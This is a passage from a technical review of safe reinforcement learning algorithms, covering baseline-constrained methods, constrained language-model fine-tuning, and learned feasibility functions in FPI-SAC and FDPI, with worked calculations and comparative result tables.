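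The rule does not enlarge the region when the policy's cost exactly equals the budget, even if a poor baseline is limiting the reward. Tsung-Yen Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the region may never grow enough to include the best policy. They suggest restarting SPACE with the last learned policy as the new baseline, which would replace the outside policy with one that training updates from time to time.

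The formula that the algorithm uses for neural networks also differs from the three steps. It calculates both corrections from the result of the reward step, so it leaves out any cost that the move towards the baseline adds. Suppose the predicted cost is 1 below the budget after the reward step, and moving towards an unsafe baseline raises it by 3. A true third step would remove the excess of 2, but the formula makes no cost correction because the policy was within the budget before the move. The next update can correct the excess, but only after the agent has run the over-budget policy.

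The convergence theorem for SPACE assumes that the cost constraint and the limit around the baseline each define a convex set of network parameters, which is not true in general. Under this and some smoothness assumptions, SPACE comes within ε of satisfying the conditions for a local optimum within a number of updates proportional to 1/ε².

Tsung-Yen Yang and colleagues tested SPACE on two simulated robot tasks, two traffic-control tasks and a car-racing game, with five runs each. They compared it with PCPO and with versions of PCPO and constrained policy optimization (CPO) that received a bonus for staying near the baseline. Only SPACE met the cost limit in every case. They report that it had ten times fewer violations and earned 40% more reward on average.

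SPACE benefited even from poor baselines. In the racing game, the baseline came from a human player's data and earned a reward of only about 5. SPACE first moved closer to it, then away as its driving improved. In the robot tasks, reward rose faster early on with a baseline above the cost budget, and faster later with one that had almost no cost. Keeping m fixed hurt performance. In the circle task, the version that widened the limit earned 2.3 times as much reward.

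The comparison with PCPO gives SPACE an advantage on the bottleneck task. SPACE used a baseline policy that had already been trained with PCPO, whereas PCPO started from scratch.

### When the baseline's return sets the threshold

In conservative exploration, the baseline's accumulated return sets a floor for the learning agent's. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, require after every run k that

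J(π_1) + … + J(π_k) ≥ (1 − α) k J(π_b),

where π_b is the baseline and α is the share of its return that the agent may give up. If the baseline earns 100 per run and α is 0.1, the first run must have an expected return of at least 90. After nine runs of the baseline, the agent has earned 900, which is also the total required after ten runs. It may then try a policy that could earn nothing.

The agent does not know a new policy's return, so the algorithm calculates a pessimistic estimate from earlier runs. If the estimated total is too low, the agent runs the baseline instead. Daoudi and colleagues obtain the estimate by importance sampling, which weights the earlier runs and does not need the environment model that an earlier algorithm required. The weights can become extreme over long runs. A policy that makes each of 100 recorded actions 1.1 times as likely gives the run a weight of almost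 14,000. The algorithm therefore caps the weights, which biases the estimate but makes it less erratic.

A poor baseline makes this constraint easier to satisfy, because the threshold falls with the baseline's return, but it also makes the guarantee less useful to the user. If the baseline is already optimal and α is small, the check may never allow the agent to try anything else. Daoudi and colleagues exclude this case from their analysis. For other baselines, they prove that the constraint holds at every run with high probability, and that the loss from falling back on the baseline grows only logarithmically with the number of runs.

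Requiring the agent to at least match a baseline policy's return constrains the learning process, whereas a cost budget also constrains the final policy. The return requirement always permits the policy with the highest reward, however dangerous it is. If the baseline earns a high return by driving too fast, the agent has to match that return, and nothing in the requirement prevents collisions.

### Fixed reference models in language-model fine-tuning

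Zheng and colleagues write the usual offline problem as maximising reward with limits on both the candidate policy's expected cost and its distance from the policy that produced the data. Constrained fine-tuning of a language model has a similar structure. The candidate is the model being fine-tuned, an action is a piece of text, and the fixed policy it must stay close to is usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training.

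*Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) is an early example that uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method trains one model to predict how helpful people will find a response and another to predict how harmful it is. It then uses the Lagrangian method to increase helpfulness while limiting the candidate's expected harm, and penalizes KL divergence from the fixed model.

The fixed model does not define which responses are harmful, but it can decide whether the two limits are compatible. Suppose that 20% of its responses are harmful and that the budget allows 1%. Even if the candidate changes nothing except how often it gives harmful responses, its KL divergence from the fixed model must be at least

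0.01 ln(0.01/0.20) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.80) ≈ 0.18.

If the distance limit is 0.1, no candidate can satisfy both constraints. If the fixed model gives harmful responses only 2% of the time, a divergence of about 0.003 is enough. With a penalty instead of a distance limit, the problem is still solvable despite the conflict, but the candidate must incur a larger penalty to become safe.

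## Learned feasibility functions: estimation errors and experimental comparisons

The proofs for feasible policy iteration assume exact knowledge of which states the previous policy keeps safe. In a task with continuous states, a neural network has to estimate this set of states from samples while the policy is still changing. Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm on twelve tasks, eight of them with neural networks, and found few violations, but the algorithms they compared it with differ from it in much more than the reference policy. In later work, they found that the estimate can get worse as the policy gets safer.

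### The action-feasibility network

FPI-SAC combines feasible policy iteration with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains repeatedly on past transitions stored in a replay buffer and rewards the policy for keeping its actions somewhat random. FPI-SAC trains a policy, two networks that estimate return, and an action-feasibility network, G(x, u). G estimates the constraint decay function for a run that starts in state x with action u and then follows the policy. If the first violation comes after N steps, the correct value is γ^N.

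The algorithm trains G on single transitions from the buffer. The target for each one is

y = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) γ Ḡ(x′, u′),

where u′ is an action that the latest policy would take in the next state x′. Ḡ is a copy of G that changes more slowly, so the target doesn't jump with every update.

A sigmoid function keeps the output of G between 0 and 1, where the correct value must lie. However, this function is almost flat near both ends, so a network that is confidently wrong would learn very slowly from the squared error. FPI-SAC instead minimises the cross-entropy

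−y log G − (1 − y) log(1 − G),

which is also smallest at G = y. Suppose that G gives an action a value of 0.01 and the target is 0.9. The gradient at the input of the sigmoid then has a size of 0.89 with cross-entropy but only 0.018 with the squared error. The network therefore corrects a badly underestimated danger much faster.

### A threshold of 0.1 instead of zero

A sigmoid never outputs exactly zero, so no action would pass the exact test G ≤ 0. FPI-SAC instead counts an action as feasible if G is below 0.1. With γ = 0.99, even an action that is certain to lead to a violation passes this test if the violation is at least 230 steps away.

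That is often harmless. A car that creeps towards the obstacle at 0.1 m/s and never brakes has a value of almost zero at 10 metres, so the algorithm counts it as safe. The value passes the 0.1 threshold about 2.3 metres from the obstacle, where the car still has plenty of room to stop. For a ship that needs several minutes to stop, the warning would come too late. Yang and colleagues therefore justify the threshold for systems in which avoiding violations for a finite number of steps is enough to avoid them forever.

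The threshold also allows some immediate risks. Because the policy is random, G estimates an average over possible runs, so an action with a 9% chance of an accident at the next step, and no danger otherwise, has a value of about 0.09 and is allowed.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning* also uses a small positive threshold, because its smooth measure of violation is slightly above zero even in safe states. In its own braking task, the learned boundary followed the true one over most of the state space but deviated more in states the agent had rarely visited.

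### Updating the policy inside and outside the region

For actions that pass the test, FPI-SAC maximises the estimated return plus the bonus for randomness, and subtracts a logarithmic barrier,

−(1/t) log(0.1 − G(x, u)).

The barrier rises without limit as G approaches 0.1. With t = 1, it is 2.3 for an action with G = 0 and 4.6 for one with G = 0.09. The algorithm raises t by 10% every 10,000 updates, so after a million updates t is almost 14,000 and the barrier matters only very close to the threshold. For actions that fail the test, FPI-SAC ignores the return and minimises G.

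Yang and colleagues chose the barrier because the previous policy is feasible inside its own region and can serve as a starting point for an interior-point method. The method then keeps every intermediate solution feasible, whatever the value of t, and they argue that this preserves the steady growth of the region. The argument holds for exact steps from a feasible point, but a gradient step has a finite length and can jump over the barrier. The network also shares its parameters between states, so a change that improves one action can make another unsafe. The algorithm then minimises G for the unsafe action, but only after the policy has changed.

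### A reference that is approximate and moving

Exact feasible policy iteration finishes evaluating π_k before it changes the policy. FPI-SAC updates G and the policy together, so it never fully evaluates any single policy. The targets for G combine actions from the latest policy with values from a slowly updated copy of G, which still reflects earlier policies. In a later implementation by the same group, this copy moves 0.5% of the way towards G at each update. It therefore takes about 138 updates to reflect half of a change in G, and the policy changes at every one of them.

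FPI-SAC uses the same learning rate for all its networks, whereas the convergence theorem for RESPO assumes that the critics learn much faster than the policy.

Even a fixed policy would be hard to evaluate near the edge of its region. If the car always brakes at 5 m/s² from 10 m/s, it needs 10.5 metres to stop in the simulation. The value is 0.83 at 10.4 metres, where the car crosses the line after 19 steps, and zero at 10.5 metres. A neural network tends to smooth out such a jump. If its estimate already falls below 0.1 at 10 metres, the estimated region will include half a metre of states from which the policy crashes.

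These errors undermine each of the exact guarantees:

- The previous policy may fail the test in a state where it is safe, so the update may have no solution there.
- A candidate that passes the test everywhere may still leave the true region, which is then no longer forward invariant.
- The proof that the region never shrinks starts from an exact solution of the recursive equation for F^k. With an approximate one, an update can lose safe states.
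- The convergence bound shrinks an old error by γ in each round, but the network can add a new error in every round.

The form of the update remains the same. The policy step treats G as a fixed function and changes only the action passed to G, so the constraint still belongs to the previous-policy type.

### Twelve tasks

Yang and colleagues first used four grid worlds small enough for tables to store all the values. In one, the agent must disable an interruption before heading for the goal, and in another, it must not push a box into a corner. Using five random seeds, they compared three forms of Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns the value of each action in each state. The version with feasible policy iteration soon reached zero violations and the optimal return in all four worlds. The Lagrangian version converged more slowly and oscillated.

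Both versions kept a second table for costs but used it differently. Suppose a risky action has a return of 10 and a cost of 0.5, while the safe alternative has a return of 4 and no cost. The Lagrangian version ranks the risky action higher until the multiplier exceeds 12. Feasible policy iteration removes the risky action as soon as it is infeasible according to the cost table.

The other eight tasks have continuous states. Four are control problems: following another vehicle at a safe distance, keeping a car in its lane, swinging up a pendulum within a limited angle, and flying a quadrotor in a circle within a height limit. In the remaining four, a simulated point robot or car must reach a goal or push a box to it without entering hazards. The experiments compared FPI-SAC with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, SAC-Lagrangian and SAC with a hand-written control barrier function, using three seeds.

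For the control problems, Yang and colleagues started an episode from each point on a grid of feasible states. The table gives the share of episodes with a violation, followed by the return, normalised so that a long-horizon model predictive controller scores 0 and a random policy scores −1.

| Method | Following a vehicle | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPI-SAC | 0%, −0.01 | 0%, −0.25 | 0%, −0.10 | 0%, −0.03 |
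| CPO | 4.2%, 0.17 | 100%, −17.56 | 0%, −0.04 | 0%, −0.06 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0%, −0.20 | 0%, −0.22 | 0%, −0.59 | 8.9%, −5.81 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8%, −1.54 | 8.7%, −0.36 | 2.9%, −0.62 | 100%, −94.34 |
| SAC with barrier | 4.2%, −0.07 | 0%, −3.84 | 8.7%, −1.34 | 31.1%, −28.43 |
| Controller without constraint | 20.8%, 0.49 | 43.5%, 0.17 | 17.4%, 1.14 | 100%, 0.03 |

FPI-SAC was the only learning method without violations on all four tasks. On each task, though, at least one competitor also had none: SAC-Lagrangian on the first three, CPO on the last two, and SAC with a barrier on lane keeping. Of these competitors, CPO earned slightly more reward than FPI-SAC on the pendulum, and SAC-Lagrangian did on lane keeping, where the difference of 0.03 is well within the variation between seeds.

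The grids were probably small. In the vehicle-following task, each seed's violation rate is a multiple of 1/24, and the quadrotor rates are consistent with a grid of 15 states. CPO's 4.2% may therefore come from a single starting state.

On the robot tasks, FPI-SAC kept its violations near zero, and its returns matched or exceeded those of the other algorithms. SAC with a barrier was also fairly safe but earned less. CPO had many violations on every robot task except pushing with the car, and SAC-Lagrangian had many on both tasks with the point robot. Yang and colleagues also plotted the learned regions for the four control problems at several stages of training. The regions grew towards the maximum ones, as the theory predicts, although they could have temporarily lost some states between the few stages plotted.

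### What else differs between the methods

Yang and colleagues attribute the competing methods' violations to infeasible updates in CPO and to the lack of a monotonic guarantee in the Lagrangian method. The experiments don't isolate either cause, because the methods also differ in how they use data. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian learn from data collected with the latest policy and then discard it. FPI-SAC keeps up to two million transitions for the control problems and four million for the robots, so it can learn much more from the same number of steps.

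SAC-Lagrangian and SAC with a barrier are closer matches to FPI-SAC because they share its optimiser and buffer. The researchers wrote the barrier's formula by hand for each task, so a poor formula could explain its results. SAC-Lagrangian has no separate rule for unsafe states and adds up costs with a multiplier, whereas FPI-SAC estimates the time to the first violation and applies a threshold.

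The two methods also differ less in their reference policy than their definitions suggest. In theory, the Lagrangian method constrains the candidate policy's own cost, but in practice SAC-Lagrangian trains a cost network on earlier policies and holds it fixed during each policy step, as FPI-SAC does with G. The same is true of the two tables in the grid worlds. These comparisons therefore mainly test whether an algorithm should exclude dangerous actions or penalize them.

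### Why a safer policy can be harder to evaluate

A network can learn where violations happen only if its data contains violations. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, describe a resulting cycle they call the safety paradox. As the policy improves, it produces fewer violations, so the estimate of the feasibility function gets worse. The algorithm then misjudges which states are feasible, and the policy becomes less safe again. Sparse rewards don't cause this cycle, because an agent that learns to reach more rewards also collects more examples of them.

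Their theory considers a simpler estimate than the one in FPI-SAC. From a state x, the agent completes K independent runs, and the estimate is the average of γ^N. If N has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected relative error is at most

|ln γ| σ/√K + (ln γ)² σ²/γ^μ.

Both terms grow with σ, and the second also grows with μ. A safer policy takes longer to reach a violation, which raises μ. A second theorem gives conditions under which the safer policy also has a variance σ² at least as large as that of a less safe policy.

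Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk along a line. The agent moves one step towards a violation with probability p and one step away otherwise. If the violation is L steps away, μ is L/(2p − 1). Their formula for the variance contains an error: it multiplies the variance of one stage by L², although the variances of L independent stages add up, which gives a factor of L. The corrected variance is

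σ² = 4p(1 − p)L/(2p − 1)³,

and it still rises as p falls towards one half. The table uses L = 10, γ = 0.99 and K = 100, and compares the bound with the actual relative standard error of the estimate.

| Probability of moving towards the violation | Average steps to violation | Variance | Error bound | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.5 | 7 | 0.35% | 0.26% |
| 60% | 50 | 1,200 | 23.5% | 2.7% |

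The safer policy is harder to evaluate, but the actual error grows about tenfold while the bound grows almost seventyfold. The second term of the bound does not shrink with more runs, even though the estimate becomes exact as K grows. A rising bound is therefore little guide to the size of the error. Relative error can also exaggerate the practical problem. An estimate of 0.002 for a true value of 0.001 is wrong by 100%, yet both are far below the threshold of 0.1.

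The theorems do not cover the policies that matter most near the end of training. The first requires the average time to a violation to be finite, which excludes any state from which the agent might stay safe forever. The second requires both policies to move towards the violation at least half the time, so even the "safer" one is still heading for a violation. Its proof also changes the policy in one state at a time and assumes the variance elsewhere stays the same, although runs from other states may pass through the changed one. If the braking car follows a deterministic policy, σ is zero, so the bound stays at zero however late the crash comes.

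The scarcity of accidents in the data is a more general problem that does not depend on randomness. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline with Limited Violation Data* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies the extreme case in which recorded data contains few or no violations. Its example is a robot whose operators stop it whenever it is about to hit something. The last recorded states are safe at the time but would soon lead to a collision if the operators did not step in. If h is −1 in every recorded state, a feasibility function of −1 everywhere fits the data perfectly, so nothing trains the algorithm to avoid those last states.

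Their method, PROCO, simulates the missing violations in a learned model of the environment. A language model turns a written description of the constraint into a cautious cost function, which also marks states close to a violation as unsafe. PROCO then generates runs that enter these states and trains the feasibility function on them. Xue and colleagues report that adding PROCO to several existing offline algorithms improved safety. The results support the idea that missing violations harm the estimate, but they don't show that the problem develops by itself as an online policy improves.

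### A second policy that looks for violations

Feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI) produces the missing violations on purpose. It trains a dual policy alongside the primal policy, the one the designer wants to use. The dual policy has its own feasibility network and chooses actions that lead to a violation as soon as possible. When more than 95% of recent actions count as feasible, the dual policy collects half of the new data, while the total amount of data stays the same.

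This second policy only supplies data. The feasibility function in the constraint still belongs to the primal policy, so the algorithm has to correct for the fact that the dual policy visits different states and takes different actions. It does so by importance sampling. For a state that the dual policy reaches after t steps, the weight is approximately the product of the ratios

π_primal(u|x) / π_dual(u|x)

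over the actions in that run up to the state. An exact weight would require a sum over every run that could have led there.

Such products can shrink quickly. If the primal policy is 5% less likely than the dual policy to take each of 100 actions, the weight is only 0.006. FDPI therefore limits the KL divergence between the two policies to 5 in both directions, but this limit is loose. At a divergence of 5, the logarithm of the ratio averages −5 per step, so ten steps give a weight of about 10⁻²². Unless the two policies stay much closer than the limit requires, the violations will have almost no influence on the primal policy's feasibility network.

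The dual policy causes accidents by design, so FDPI is suitable only for training in a simulator. Yang and colleagues aim only for a safe final policy and make no claim of safety during training, which exact feasible policy iteration can offer.

### How much the second policy helps

Yang and colleagues tested FDPI on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds and two million steps per run. The comparison includes SAC-FPI, the same algorithm without the dual policy. Unlike the similarly named FPI-SAC, SAC-FPI has no logarithmic barrier, trains its feasibility network with the squared error, and discounts safety at 0.97 instead of 0.99. With a discount of 0.97, a threshold of 0.1 excludes violations 76 or more steps away.

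Violations made up less than 1% of SAC-FPI's stored data in nearly every task. In most tasks, the share was about ten times as high for FDPI, which adds the dual policy. Yang and colleagues also compared both algorithms' feasibility estimates with the outcomes of completed runs, using 100,000 states in each of four tasks. FDPI's errors clustered more tightly around zero than SAC-FPI's. The two algorithms differ only in the dual policy and its data, so this is good evidence that additional violations improve the estimate.

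The table gives the average cost (unsafe steps per episode), then the return. All four methods use the same network sizes, replay buffer and cost limit of zero. The penalty method subtracts cost with a fixed weight of 1 and has no feasible region. It builds on DSAC-T, a newer relative of SAC.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | Fixed penalty | SAC-FPI | FDPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 0.09, 14.7 | 0.58, 24.7 | 0.61, 26.5 | 0.09, 25.8 |
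| PointPush | 2.27, 14.5 | 0.38, 21.1 | 0.78, 19.1 | 0.44, 22.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.00, 2,784 | 0.00, 2,761 | 0.00, 2,809 | 0.00, 2,832 |
| Walker2d | 0.00, 2,681 | 0.01, 2,752 | 0.01, 2,787 | 0.00, 2,620 |
| Humanoid | 0.10, 5,213 | 0.05, 5,229 | 0.09, 5,351 | 0.01, 5,270 |
| SafetyHopper | 84.39, 1,585 | 6.70, 3,122 | 2.23, 2,948 | 0.33, 3,119 |

The dual policy made the clearest difference on PointGoal, where it cut the cost from 0.61 to 0.09 with little loss of return. On PointPush, the costs of SAC-FPI and FDPI varied so much between seeds that the difference could be due to chance. Both had zero cost on HalfCheetah. Across all 14 tasks, FDPI had the lowest normalised cost, and its return was almost as high as SAC-FPI's, which was the highest.

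The fixed penalty's results are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a feasible region explains the gains. The fixed penalty uses no region, yet its cost was lower than SAC-FPI's on PointPush and Humanoid and about the same on PointGoal. Its strong results may come from DSAC-T. SAC-FPI did much better than SAC-Lagrangian on SafetyHopper and PointPush. On PointGoal, SAC-Lagrangian was safer, but its return was almost 50% lower.

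The older trust-region methods did poorly, probably in part because they had too little data. CPO earned a return of only 1.5 on PointGoal after two million steps. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning*, which used different settings, CPO earned 22.4 on the same task, with violations in half of its episodes.

Yang and colleagues also varied three settings of FDPI on eight tasks. The table gives averages relative to unconstrained PPO.

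| Setting | Value | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility threshold | 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.878 |
| | 0.1 (default) | 0.003 | 0.938 |
| | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.964 |
| Share of feasible actions that activates the dual policy | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.923 |
| | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.949 |
| | 0.95 (default) | 0.003 | 0.938 |
| | 0.98 | 0.007 | 0.934 |
| Limit on KL divergence | 2 | 0.002 | 0.890 |
| | 5 (default) | 0.003 | 0.938 |
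| | 10 | 0.060 | 0.833 |

A stricter feasibility threshold made the policy safer but more cautious. Return fell most on Humanoid, from 0.81 to 0.49, when the threshold was lowered from 0.1 to 0.05. Using the dual policy more often helped up to a point, but at an activation share of 0.5 the average cost rose, almost entirely because of CarPush, a task in which a car pushes a box. Raising the KL limit to 10 also affected CarPush most, increasing its cost to 0.387 and reducing its return from 0.934 to 0.021. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the wider gap between the two policies, which makes the importance-sampling correction less reliable.

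### Tests by other researchers

The group that designed FPI-SAC and FDPI also ran the experiments with them. The closest outside test is of feasible region iteration (FRI), an earlier method by some of the same researchers. FRI also learns a constraint decay function and is designed to expand the feasible region towards the maximum one, but it is a different algorithm. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning* ran FRI's original SAC-based code on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds to compare FRI with a new method, CCPO. The table gives the share of episodes with a violation, followed by the return.

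| Task | FRI | CCPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 4.8%, 18.1 | 4.9%, 23.7 | 50.2%, 22.4 | 46.5%, 19.3 |
| CarGoal | 6.6%, 30.7 | 0.5%, 28.6 | 46.9%, 12.7 | 48.5%, 25.8 |
| DoggoGoal | 8.3%, 10.1 | 0.3%, 25.1 | 4.8%, 25.7 | 3.3%, 21.9 |
| RacecarGoal | 83.6%, 25.9 | 4.5%, 13.9 | 26.1%, 17.7 | 17.6%, 3.3 |

FRI had far fewer violations than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on the first two tasks, which agrees with its designers' results. On DoggoGoal, which uses a four-legged robot, it had more violations than either, and its return varied widely between seeds. On RacecarGoal, it violated the constraint in more than 80% of episodes while earning the highest return of all the methods. A feasibility network that wrongly accepts dangerous actions could produce this pattern, but the experiment did not measure the network's errors. The results do show that a learned feasible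 region does not guarantee safety on a new task.

None of these experiments changes only the reference policy. Satija and colleagues came closer when they computed their backward-value constraint from an older copy of the policy, but that version also pulled the new policy towards the copy. A direct test would use the same SAC algorithm, feasibility function, threshold and rule for unsafe states throughout. One version would hold the feasibility network fixed on a single previous policy for many updates, another would let it change continuously, and a third would use the simulator to evaluate each candidate from fresh runs. The third would need far more simulation, so a fair comparison would report results both per policy update and per simulated step.
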